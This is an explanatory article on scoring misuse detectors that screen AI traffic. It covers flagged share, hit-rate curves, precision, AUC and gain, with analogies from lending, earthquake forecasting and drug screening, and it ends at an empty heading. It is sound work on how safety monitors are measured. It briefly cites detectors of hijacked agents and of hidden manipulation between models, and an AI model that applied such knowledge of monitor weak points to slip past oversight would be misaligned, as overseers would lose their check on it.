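# Evaluating misuse detectors by the share of traffic they must flag

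## What a misuse detector does, and why accuracy is a poor score for it

A misuse detector automatically checks what users send to an AI system, what the system answers, or both, and flags cases in which someone may be seeking help with something harmful, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, also train the models to refuse such requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that this training does not yet prevent all misuse and that separate detectors on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models.

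Accuracy, or how often a detector is right, is close to useless as a score for misuse detection. Almost all traffic is harmless, so a detector can be right nearly every time without catching any misuse.

### Scores, thresholds and flags

A detector usually gives each unit of traffic a score, which is higher for more suspicious traffic. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags every unit that scores above it. A unit may be a single request, a session or a whole account. In the running example below, it is an exchange, meaning one request and its response.

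*Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (Machlica, Bartos and Sofka, 2017) uses sets of 40 decision trees to search companies' web traffic for malware. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a log entry, then votes "malicious" or "legitimate". The entry's score is the share of trees that vote "malicious".

The detector that scores a language model's traffic is often a language model too. One of the detectors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) prompts a general-purpose model for up to five guesses at the user's goal, each with a probability of harm, and takes the largest probability as the score. Other detectors in the benchmark are smaller models trained specifically for safety work. But in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), frontier models simply told to sort prompts into harmful and benign did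 better overall than every specialised product in the comparison.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made the detectors around its model Claude Fable 5 very broad. At launch they blocked almost all biology queries, and Anthropic accepted the many false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind the detector and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own tests.

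A flag can lead to several responses besides a switch to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for software developers, the company may hold back a response while further checks run, stop the request, or block the individual user. If an organisation's traffic repeatedly scores high, OpenAI sends a warning and may eventually cut off the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also describes trained staff who read flagged conversations in context and then dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the account, with a referral to the police where the danger to others looks imminent and credible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the checks on the company's newest model will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. An operator can flag only a limited share of traffic because these responses take up staff hours and computing time or try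 users' patience.

### Five quantities and a running example

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day, it catches 900 harmful exchanges, misses 100, and raises 9,999 false alarms among the 9,999,000 harmless exchanges.

The traffic contains $N$ units, of which $H$ are harmful. The detector flags $T$ of the harmful units and $F$ of the harmless ones.

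| Quantity | Meaning | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all units that are harmful | $H/N$ | 1,000 of 10,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Hit rate | Share of harmful units that the detector flags | $T/H$ | 900 of 1,000 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless units that the detector flags | $F/(N-H)$ | 9,999 of 9,999,000 = 0.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged units that are harmful | $T/(T+F)$ | 900 of 10,899 = 8.3% |
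| Flagged share | Share of all units that the detector flags | $(T+F)/N$ | 10,899 of 10,000,000 = 0.109% |

The hit rate is also called recall, detection rate or true-positive rate. The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, but the first is a share of all harmless exchanges and the second is a share of all flags. In this example, the detector wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in a thousand, yet eleven of every twelve flags are wrong.

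### What happens to accuracy and precision when harm is rare

Accuracy is the share of all units, harmful and harmless, that the detector judges correctly. The detector in the example makes 10,099 mistakes a day (100 misses and 9,999 false alarms), so its accuracy is 99.90%. A program that flags nothing makes 1,000 mistakes a day, so it has a higher accuracy, 99.99%, even though it misses every harmful unit.

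The comparison comes out this way because a detector, compared with flagging nothing, corrects $T$ errors and introduces $F$ new ones. It therefore improves accuracy only if $T > F$, meaning that more than half of its flags are right. Nothing about misuse makes one half the right threshold. An operator who has to look at 10,899 exchanges to find 900 harmful ones may think that well worth doing, since the alternative is to look through 10 million. Accuracy counts a missed request for help with a pathogen and an interrupted homework question as equal errors, but Anthropic's choice at the launch of Fable 5 shows that an operator may consider one far more serious than the other.

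Precision does not have this defect, but it depends heavily on the mix of traffic. Suppose a researcher tests the same detector on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless exchanges, and it flags 9,000 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 99.9%, compared with 8.3% in deployment, even though the detector and its threshold are the same.

With $h$ for the hit rate, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $\pi$ for the prevalence, the link between the two results is

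$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{h}{f}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The left side is the number of right flags for each wrong one. In the example, $h/f$ is 900, which is high, but there are 9,999 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. Dividing 900 by 9,999 gives about one right flag for every eleven wrong ones.

The same arithmetic applies to any search for rare things. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that check the references in academic papers, and puts the precision of the model GPT-5.1 at 4.0% if 2% of references are bad. Some DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad references and still ended up below 3%, which implies that they flagged more than half of the sound ones too. What decides precision at a given prevalence is the ratio of $h$ to $f$, and *HALLMARK* draws a useful consequence from this: the ranking of tools on a benchmark carries over to any prevalence,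 while their precision does not. (The carry-over requires that the harmless material in the benchmark resembles the harmless material in deployment, which is a large requirement.)

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows how one detector's precision falls as attacks become rarer. The detector looks for AI agents that an attacker has turned against their users. When 2% of the agents' runs contained an attack, its precision was 7.6%, meaning that 7.6% of its flags were right and it raised about twelve false alerts for each true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the calculated precision is 0.40%. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether language models can spot hidden manipulation in the output of other models, and found that precision dropped sharply even at a prevalence of 5%.

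A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence it assumes, and published assumptions about prevalence differ enormously. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision on the assumption that 8% of queries are malicious, a share it takes from earlier work on real-world use. At that prevalence, 98.7% of the flags raised by the detector in the running example would be correct. Much of the gap between 8% and 0.01% probably comes from different definitions of harmful, since rude or mildly illicit requests are common and surely far outnumber serious attempts at mass harm.

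### Flagged share and false-positive rate

In the running example, the flagged share (0.109%) and the false-positive rate (0.1%) are nearly equal, and people use one in place of the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares its detectors' false-positive rates partly by the share of production traffic they refused in the first week after deployment, which is a flagged share. This substitution is often harmless, because the flagged share exceeds the false-positive rate by $\pi(h-f)$, which is at most the prevalence.

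The flagged share differs greatly from the false-positive rate in two situations. The first is a test set that is half harmful, where the example's detector has a flagged share of 45% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The second is when the detector is much better. A detector with the same hit rate but a false-positive rate of only 0.001% would flag 0.01% of the example's traffic, ten times its false-positive rate, because most of its flags would be hits.

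The more important difference is what an operator must know to compute them. An operator can compute the flagged share by counting flags and dividing by traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a count. Anthropic had a model search the affected traffic afterward, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, roughly nine in a million if one transcript is one chat. Most came from the company's own teams or from people whose job was to attack the system. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. These figures are enough to compute the flagged share, but not to tell how many harmful chats the search missed.

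Measuring a false-positive rate requires traffic known to be harmless, and the rate depends on which traffic one picks. The detectors in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26.05% of those in a harder one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* follows a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs, 38.7% of deliberately difficult harmless runs and 21.8% of runs in which an attack had failed. The false-positive rate therefore also depends on whether one counts failed attacks as harmless.

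The operator does not know how many units of live traffic are harmless. Machlica and colleagues showed how this affects the false-positive rate, using data from more than 100 companies and about 350,000 users. Their detector for one kind of malware correctly identified 1,234 infected users and wrongly flagged 134 others. If every user without a detected incident was clean, the false-positive rate is 134 divided by 348,766, or 0.038%. If half of all devices were infected, the number of clean users falls by half and the rate doubles to 0.077%. (Their second calculation subtracts the 1,234 infected users one time too many, which hardly changes the figure.) Both rates look tiny, even though the first assumption describes a healthy network and the second a catastrophic one.

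The hit rate depends far more on what one assumes about the unflagged users. If everyone else was clean, the detector caught all 1,234 infected users, a hit rate of 100%. If half of the devices were infected, it caught 1,234 of 175,000, or 0.7%. The flagged share is 0.39% under any assumption about the unflagged users. Machlica and colleagues reported precision, about 90% here, because analysts can measure it by checking only the flagged users. That is reasonable for a security team that wants to know whether an alert is worth its time, but precision doesn't show whether the true hit rate is nearer 100% or 0.7%.

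### Precision at 1%, 5% and 10%: an audit of a text-safety service

Evaluators who cannot know the prevalence can still report precision at several assumed prevalences. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, did this for Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse on platforms with young users. The vendor engaged ImproveIT Solutions for the study, and that firm commissioned and funded the audit, though according to Tuzhykov the vendor could correct only factual errors in the manuscript. Language models wrote all 2,332 messages and conversations in the test set, about half of which are harmful. A case counts as flagged if the service recommends some action, such as moderator review or blocking.

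The results for English text, in per cent:

| Type of harm | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Precision on the test set | Lower bound at 1% prevalence | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 19.5 | 55.7 | 72.7 |
| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1 | 1.7 | 98.2 | 12.8 | 43.4 | 61.8 |
| Social engineering | 92.5 | 4.3 | 95.7 | 8.3 | 32.1 | 49.9 |
| Romance scams | 85.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 56.5 | 73.3 |
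| Gambling harm | 85.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 73.4 |
| Bullying | 89.1 | 1.7 | 98.1 | 11.9 | 41.4 | 59.9 |

Tuzhykov made the estimates in the last three columns deliberately cautious by using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate and the upper end of the interval for the false-positive rate. With the observed rates instead, between 18% and 36% of flags would be right at 1% prevalence in the three categories that had any false alarms. In the other three, the observed precision is 100% at every prevalence, but this is not credible because each category had only 115 to 118 harmless English cases. Having no false alarms in so few cases is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.2%. By the same kind of interval, it would take about 3,800 harmless cases with no false alarms to lower that limit to the 0.1% used in the running example.

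Even 1% is a high prevalence compared with that example. At 0.01%, a detector with the observed rates for social engineering would flag more than 4% of all traffic, and only about one flag in 470 would be correct. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary platform, since most of the harmless cases deliberately resemble harmful ones. Tuzhykov also considers the figures pessimistic for everyday traffic, but optimistic for platforms where people mostly discuss money, dating or games, and advises operators to measure false alarms on their own traffic.

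In the gambling category, the service's risk score separated the harmful cases from the harmless ones perfectly, but the rule that turns the score into a recommended action missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. A lower threshold on the score would have caught them all without any false alarms on that test set. A single pair of hit rate and false-positive rate doesn't show this, because it describes the detector at one setting. The hit-rate curve covers all settings by plotting the hit rate against the flagged share as the threshold moves.

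## The curve of hit rate against flagged share

To draw a hit-rate curve, an evaluator needs a sample of traffic and must know which units are harmful. The evaluator sorts the units by score, from most to least suspicious, and starts with a threshold so high that the detector flags nothing. The evaluator then lowers the threshold to flag one more unit at a time, each time plotting the flagged share so far on the horizontal axis and the hit rate so far on the vertical axis. The curve starts at zero on both axes and ends at 100% on both, where the detector flags everything and so misses nothing.

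Ten exchanges are enough for a small example. Two of them are harmful, and the detector ranks these two first and fourth:

| Flags so far | Newest flag | Flagged share | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Harmless | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | Harmless | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | Harmful | 40% | 100% | 25% |
| 5 to 10 | Harmless | 50% to 100% | 100% | 37.5% to 100% |

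Every flag moves the curve one step to the right, and a correct flag also moves it up. A good detector puts the harmful units near the top of the ranking, so its curve climbs early and then flattens.

The curve depends only on how the detector's scores rank the units. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring them all leaves the ranking unchanged, so the curve stays the same. A detector can therefore have an excellent curve even if a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of harm.

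Many detectors give the same score to many units. The malware detector of Machlica and colleagues has 40 trees that vote, so it can produce only 41 different scores, and no threshold can separate units that share a score. If 2% of traffic shares the top score and the operator can inspect only 1%, the score cannot help the operator choose which half to inspect. *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems* (Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche, 2003), a study of how banks can test their credit ratings, joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines. A point on such a line gives the hit rate an operator can expect from choosing among the tied units at random.

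### The formula for the flagged share, and two reference lines

The detector's flags consist of right flags and wrong flags. Dividing each group by all traffic, with $s$ for the flagged share and the other letters as before, gives

$$s=\frac{T+F}{N}=\frac{H}{N}\cdot\frac{T}{H}+\frac{N-H}{N}\cdot\frac{F}{N-H}=\pi h+(1-\pi)f$$

In the running example, flagged harmful exchanges make up 0.01% × 90% = 0.009% of traffic and flagged harmless ones make up 99.99% × 0.1% = 0.09999%, so the flagged share is about 0.109%. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) uses the same equation for borrowers who may default, and calls $s$ the alarm rate. *Earthquake forecasting* (Gertsik, Kelbert and Krichevets, 2013) solves it for the false-positive rate, $f=(s-\pi h)/(1-\pi)$, and obtains the precision as $\pi h/s$. The prevalence and one point on the hit-rate curve are therefore enough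 to calculate both the false-positive rate and the precision.

The formula also gives the curve of a random flagger, which flags every unit with the same probability $q$ and ignores its content. Its expected hit rate and false-positive rate are both $q$, so its flagged share is $\pi q+(1-\pi)q=q$. Hit rate and flagged share are equal, which makes the curve a diagonal line at any prevalence. In the running example, an operator who picks 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges by lot will find, on average, one of the 1,000 harmful ones. (This is an easy baseline to beat, and harder ones exist.)

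A perfect detector scores every harmful unit above every harmless one. As long as its flagged share is below the prevalence, all its flags are correct, so $f=0$ and $h=s/\pi$. The hit rate reaches 100% at $s=\pi$ and stays there. No detector can do better, because hits cannot exceed flags. In the running example, the perfect detector reaches 100% after 1,000 flags, or 0.01% of traffic, so its curve looks vertical there on an ordinary plot.

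On a test set that is half harmful, the perfect line is far less steep. Even a perfect detector must flag half of such a set to catch everything, and at a flagged share of 10% it catches only 20%. A curve drawn from a balanced test set greatly understates what the detector could catch in live traffic at the same flagged share. The remedy is to measure the hit rate and the false-positive rate on the test set at each threshold, then compute the flagged share from the formula using the prevalence expected in deployment. Tasche separates the two steps in the same way for loans, where the default rate in an old sample may differ from the current one. He assumes that the score distributions of defaulters and of other borrowers have not changed since the old sample. For a misuse detector, this means that harmful and harmless test traffic must each resemble their live counterparts, which is a demanding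 requirement.

The slope of the curve is informative as well. When an operator lowers the threshold slightly, the flagged share grows by $\Delta s$ and the hit rate by $\Delta h$, so that

$$\text{share of the new flags that are harmful}=\frac{H\,\Delta h}{N\,\Delta s}=\pi\,\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta s}$$

Where the curve is parallel to the diagonal, with a slope of 1, newly flagged traffic contains no more harm than traffic picked at random. Further right, a good detector's curve is nearly flat, so the operator inspects much more traffic for few additional hits. The precision of all flags together hides this because it averages the early flags with the later ones, far fewer of which are harmful.

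### How it differs from the ROC and precision-recall curves

The most common plot for judging detectors is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the hit rate against the false-positive rate. The curve of hit rate against flagged share has the same vertical axis, and at any threshold the horizontal positions of the two curves differ by at most the prevalence. In the running example, that difference is too small to see on an ordinary plot. Tasche notes that the two curves coincide at zero prevalence.

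The ROC curve and the hit-rate curve differ at the far left, where the flagged share is at most a few times the prevalence. A perfect detector makes no false alarms, so its ROC curve rises vertically, but it must flag 0.01% of traffic before its hit-rate curve reaches the top. An operator who can inspect only a few thousand exchanges out of 10 million works in this region.

The ROC curve does not change with prevalence, so it is better for carrying results from a test set to live traffic. The hit-rate curve has the operator's workload on its horizontal axis, so the operator can read off the hit rate at a given inspection budget. Converting either curve to the other is easy, but a published curve is of little use for planning if the budget is 0.1% and the axis is unreadable below 1%. A logarithmic horizontal axis solves that problem for both curves.

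The precision-recall curve plots precision against the hit rate, which is also called recall. Because precision is $\pi h/s$, each point on the hit-rate curve corresponds to a point on the precision-recall curve at a fixed prevalence. The random flagger becomes a horizontal line at the height of the prevalence, as Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in their review, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*. In the running example, that line is at 0.01%. The detector's precision of 8.3% looks poor on a scale that runs to 100%, but harm is more than 800 times as common in the traffic it flags as in the traffic as a whole.

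A precision-recall curve suits a reviewer who wants to know what share of alerts will be worth reading. But precision depends on how common harm is, so curves from test sets with different shares of harm are not comparable. Neither axis shows the number of alerts, which the reader has to compute from the precision, the hit rate and the number of harmful units.

### Why the area under the curve adds nothing to AUC

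Researchers often summarize a ROC curve by the area under it (AUC). Engelmann and colleagues, whose harmful units are companies that become insolvent, show that AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful unit gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one, if a tie counts as half a success. The example with ten exchanges has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one harmful and one harmless exchange. The detector puts 14 of them in the right order, so its AUC is 14/16, or 0.875.

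The half credit for ties matters. Tasche finds that useless detectors get an AUC above one half when an evaluator applies the standard formula for smooth score distributions to scores with ties. A detector that gives every unit the same score would get an AUC of 1, the same as a perfect detector.

One could hope that the area under the hit-rate curve contains something that AUC lacks, since its horizontal axis is different. It does not. A small move along the curve changes the flagged share by $ds=\pi\,dh+(1-\pi)\,df$, so the area is

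$$\int h\,ds=\pi\int_0^1 h\,dh+(1-\pi)\int h\,df=\frac{\pi}{2}+(1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}$$

The first integral is the area of a triangle and equals one half for every detector. The second is the area under the ROC curve. Engelmann and colleagues use sums to prove the same result for scores that take a limited number of values. For the ten exchanges, where the prevalence is 20%, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.8. Joining the points in the table with straight lines and adding up the area under them also gives 0.8.

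The area under the hit-rate curve depends only on AUC and prevalence, and prevalence is a property of the traffic. A detector with an AUC of 0.983 has an area of 0.983 at a prevalence of 0.01%, but 0.742 on a test set that is half harmful. Credit analysts remove this dependence by dividing the area between the curve and the diagonal, $(1-\pi)(\text{AUC}-\tfrac12)$, by the same area for a perfect detector, $\tfrac12(1-\pi)$. They call the result the accuracy ratio, and *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* also calls it the Gini coefficient. It equals 2 × AUC − 1, so it ranks detectors exactly as AUC does.

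AUC can also miss information that a score contains. Engelmann and colleagues describe a score that is very high or very low for companies that default and in between for healthy ones. Its AUC is close to 0.5, the value for random guessing, even though the score separates the groups well. Ranking units by how much more common their score is among harmful units than among harmless ones (the likelihood ratio) fixes this. In the German central bank's data on small and medium companies, this ranking raised the AUC of one measure, the change in sales relative to assets, from 0.586 to 0.613. On a hit-rate curve, the problem appears as a stretch where the slope increases again from left to right, which means that the detector has ranked a group with a larger share of harmful units below one with a smaller share.

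AUC covers every flagged share from 0% to 100%, which is a more serious problem for misuse detection. If an operator can inspect only 0.1% of traffic, nearly all of the area comes from thresholds the operator will never use.

### Two detectors with the same AUC

Suppose detectors A and B both give harmless exchanges normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Detector A's scores for harmful exchanges have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Detector B's have mean 4.74 and standard deviation 2, so they are higher on average but also more spread out.

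With $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, a detector whose harmful scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has the following rates at threshold $t$:

$$f=\Phi(-t),\qquad h=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-t}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

These are Tasche's formulas, with the direction of the scores reversed because a low score is bad in credit rating. The AUC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt2)$ for A and $\Phi(4.74/\sqrt5)$ for B, both equal to 0.983. The two detectors therefore look equally good by AUC or by the area under the hit-rate curve.

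In the traffic of the running example, their hit rates are:

| Flagged share | Flags a day | Hit rate of A | Hit rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 22% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 46% | 79% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 75% | 89% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| 25% | 2,500,000 | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| 46.5% | 4,650,000 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

With a budget of 10,000 flags a day, B catches about 330 more harmful exchanges than A. But to catch 99% of them, A has to flag only a quarter of all traffic, while B has to flag almost half. The curves cross at a flagged share of about 10.4%, where both detectors catch 96%.

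The curves cross because B's scores for harmful exchanges are more spread out. B scores many of them so high that hardly any harmless exchange matches them, so flagging a small share of traffic is enough to catch them. But it also scores about nine in a thousand harmful exchanges below the average harmless one, compared with about one in a thousand for A, and catching these means flagging a huge amount of harmless traffic. B would suit an operator whose staff read every flagged exchange, while A would be the better first screen if a second detector, more expensive to run, can check a quarter of all traffic.

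At a flagged share of 0.1%, 4.6% of A's flags are correct, but only about 1.2% of the exchanges right at the threshold are harmful. The second figure is the relevant one for an operator considering a larger budget, because it describes the exchanges that the additional staff would read first.

Real scores rarely follow a bell curve so far into the tails, so the exact percentages are only illustrative. Two curves can cross even when the scores don't follow a bell curve, and a statistical test on AUC will not reveal the crossing. Engelmann and colleagues compared two rating models on about 200,000 company balance sheets, about 825 of them from companies that defaulted. The AUCs were 0.812 and 0.808, and the difference was highly significant (p = 0.0007) because the models made very similar errors and the sample was large. A and B have equal AUCs, so such a test has no difference to detect,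 yet their hit rates differ by 33 percentage points at a budget of 0.1%.

### The same curve in lending, marketing and earthquake forecasting

Banks call the hit-rate curve the cumulative accuracy profile. They sort borrowers from the worst rating to the best and plot the share of all defaults against the share of all borrowers. In 2003, Engelmann and colleagues described it as the most popular technique for validating ratings and cited a paper from the rating agency Moody's, by Sobehart, Keenan and Stein (2000), for a detailed explanation. Marketers call the curve a cumulative gains chart. They use it to show the share of all likely buyers a company reaches if it contacts a given share of its customers, starting with the most promising. Open Risk Manual's *Discriminatory Power* lists both charts among the tools for assessing credit scorecards.

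Seismologists plot the curve upside down. In a series of papers that began in 1990, G. Molchan treated earthquake prediction as a repeated decision about whether to declare an alarm for the next short period, given the data available at that moment. *Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan and Keilis-Borok, 2008) describes the resulting diagram, which plots the share of earthquakes missed, $n$, against the share of time under alarm, $\tau$. Here $n$ is $1-h$ and $\tau$ is the flagged share. Random guessing lies on the diagonal $n+\tau=1$, which runs from the optimist, who never declares an alarm and misses every earthquake, to the pessimist, who keeps the alarm on all the time.

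Perfect prediction in this diagram is the corner where both $n$ and $\tau$ are zero. A perfect misuse detector cannot reach that corner, because it still has to flag the harmful units. A perfect earthquake forecaster can approach it because an earthquake takes up almost no time, so the prevalence shrinks towards zero as the forecaster divides time into shorter periods. In that limit, the flagged share equals the false-positive rate, and Molchan's diagram is a ROC curve flipped vertically.

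Gertsik and colleagues, who divide space and time into cells of fixed size, object to using the diagram as a statistical test because it compares the cells that contain an earthquake with all cells, rather than with the cells that contain none. The objection is right about testing, since a flagged share is not an error rate. It matters much less to someone who wants to know how much must be flagged to reach a given hit rate, and the formula for $f$ above converts between the flagged share and the error rate. In their own example for California, which uses cells 150 kilometres wide and six months long, alarms covered 3.4% of the cells and caught 81.8% of the strong earthquakes. They advise taking these figures "with a pinch of salt", because the method had too many adjustable parameters and they had fitted it to the same record of past earthquakes.

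An operator can also use Molchan's approach to choose a point on the curve. Suppose each missed event causes a loss of $\alpha$ and each period of alarm causes a loss of $\beta$. Molchan and Keilis-Borok prove that the best strategy is to declare an alarm whenever the expected number of events in the period exceeds $\beta/\alpha$. For a misuse detector, this means flagging every exchange whose probability of being harmful exceeds the loss from a flag divided by the loss from a miss. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a flag, the operator should flag everything with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful.

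The rule compares the two detectors above by how much a miss counts relative to a flag, instead of by a fixed budget. B is better as long as a miss counts less than about 29,000 times as much as a flag, and A is better beyond that. At that ratio, B's best setting flags about 8% of traffic and A's flags about 12.5%. An operator who cannot inspect nearly that much should choose B, however bad a miss is.

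The rule assumes that the total loss depends only on the two shares. Molchan and Keilis-Borok point out that it can fail if switching an alarm on or off causes a loss of its own, for instance because people stop believing a forecaster after repeated false alarms. The rule could also fail for a misuse detector if a user's third interruption in an hour does more damage than the first.

When alarms specify places as well as times, the forecaster has to decide how much each region counts towards $\tau$. *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan, 2008) analyses this problem. Suppose a country consists of two regions of equal area, one of which has 90% of the earthquakes. A permanent alarm in that region covers half of the area and catches 90% of the earthquakes. It looks much better than random guessing, although it contains no information about when an earthquake will come. A misuse detector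 could look skilful in the same way by flagging every question about virology.

Molchan proves that strategies of this kind fall exactly on the diagonal only if each region is weighted by its earthquake rate. The permanent alarm then covers 90% of the weighted space and catches 90% of the events. For social and economic questions, he suggests weighting by population instead. Zhang and colleagues report that both area and past earthquake rates are currently used as weights. Gertsik and colleagues reject weighting by earthquake rate as a guide to economic damage because it gives little weight to alarms in quiet regions, where people have taken few precautions and a strong earthquake therefore does more damage.

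## Single numbers read off the curve

An operator choosing among a dozen detectors, or retraining one every month, will want to summarize each curve with a number that reflects the thresholds in use, which AUC does not. Such a number is either read from a single point on the curve or averaged over the range of flag rates the operator can handle.

### Fixing the budget or fixing the hit rate

An operator with a fixed inspection budget can ask what hit rate a detector reaches within it. An operator who has decided how much misuse it must catch can ask the reverse, which is how much traffic the detector has to flag to catch that much. For detectors A and B, which have the same AUC, the answers to the second question are:

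| Required hit rate | Flagged share of A | Flagged share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| 99% | 25% | 46.5% |

Detector B needs about 510 flags to catch half of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in a day, while detector A needs about 14,000. But to catch 99% of them, A needs fewer flags than B. The required hit rate can therefore determine which detector ranks higher, so an evaluator should choose it before looking at the results.

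Fixing the hit rate also exposes detectors that beat random flagging but are still of no practical use. In *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves*, Wheeler (2019) ranked areas by their assaults and checked how many homicides the top areas contained. The ranking did better than random, but police would have had to cover many areas to reach a substantial share of the homicides. Wheeler doubted that homicide was concentrated enough to justify sending patrols to hot spots.

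### Gain

Gain is the hit rate divided by the flagged share, $h/s$, so a random flagger has a gain of 1. The detector in the running example catches 90% of the harm by flagging 0.109% of traffic, a gain of about 826.

Several fields use this ratio under other names. Seismologists call it probability gain. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig introduced it to policing as the prediction accuracy index in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime* (2008). The index divides the percentage of crimes inside the predicted hot spots by the percentage of the study area that the hot spots cover. A map that captures 80% of crimes in 40% of the area scores 2, and one that captures 25% in half of the area scores 0.5. They didn't want to use the hit rate alone, because it reaches 100% if the map marks the whole city. They also rejected crimes per square kilometre of hot spot, because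 that figure ignores the size of the city.

Drug researchers call the ratio the enrichment factor. They use software to rank large collections of molecules by how likely each is to bind to a given protein, and then test the top of the list in the laboratory. Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024), in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, define the true enrichment as the share of binders among the selected molecules divided by their share among all molecules. They then use Bayes' theorem to show that this equals the hit rate divided by the flagged share. In the notation used here, precision is $\pi h/s$, so

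$$\text{gain}=\frac{h}{s}=\frac{\text{precision}}{\pi}$$

Gain cannot exceed $1/\pi$, because precision cannot exceed 100%, and it cannot exceed $1/s$, because the hit rate cannot exceed 100%. *Structure-Based Virtual Screening*, a review of methods for ranking molecules, gives the same two limits for the enrichment factor. In the running example, the first limit is 10,000. The second is lower when the detector flags more than 0.01% of traffic, and at a flagged share of 1% no detector can have a gain above 100.

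On a test set that is half harmful, gain cannot exceed 2, even for a perfect detector. Brocidiacono and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in DUD-E, a standard drug benchmark with about 61 presumed non-binders for each binder. Gain on DUD-E cannot go much above 60, but they estimate that software needs a gain of around 1,000 to compete with testing hundreds of thousands of molecules in the laboratory. They instead measure the hit rate on known binders and the flagged share on a separate set of random molecules, without checking whether any of those bind. At a flagged share of 0.1%, the best of eight scoring methods had a median gain of 42 by the standard formula and 77 by theirs.

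The same method works for misuse, with known harmful exchanges in place of binders and random live traffic in place of random molecules. The known examples must resemble the harmful requests that the detector will process. The size of the traffic sample determines the smallest flagged share on the curve that an evaluator can measure, which is 0.1% for 1,000 random units.

A gain figure means little without the flagged share at which it was measured. Detector A's gain is about 2,200 at a flagged share of 0.01% and about 4 at 25%. Very different results can also have the same gain. A map that captures 2% of crimes in 1% of the area has the same prediction accuracy index as one that captures 80% in 40%, so Chainey and colleagues suggest looking at the hit rate alongside the index.

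Gain is also unstable when the detector flags very little. In *ANADEF*, Mohammadigheymasi, Mousavi and Pombo (2026) divided the Zagros mountains of Iran and their surroundings into 18,000 cells and raised alarms in cells where two indicators of earthquake risk both passed a threshold. With strict thresholds, the alarm covered about eight cells, and one of the 15 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more fell in them. That is a hit rate of 6.7%, which divided by the flagged share of 0.044% gives a gain of about 152. If that earthquake had struck just outside the alarm, the gain would have been zero. They therefore reject gain as a criterion for choosing thresholds.

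Drug researchers have the same difficulty. In *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022) observe that the uncertainty is often large because researchers care about small tested fractions, and that they almost never consider it before declaring one algorithm better than another. Brocidiacono and colleagues propose reporting the largest gain at any measurable flagged share, preferably as a lower confidence bound. The bound is necessary because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. On their benchmark, the highest such value for any of the three standard programs was 50 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 100).

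### The difference between hit rate and flagged share

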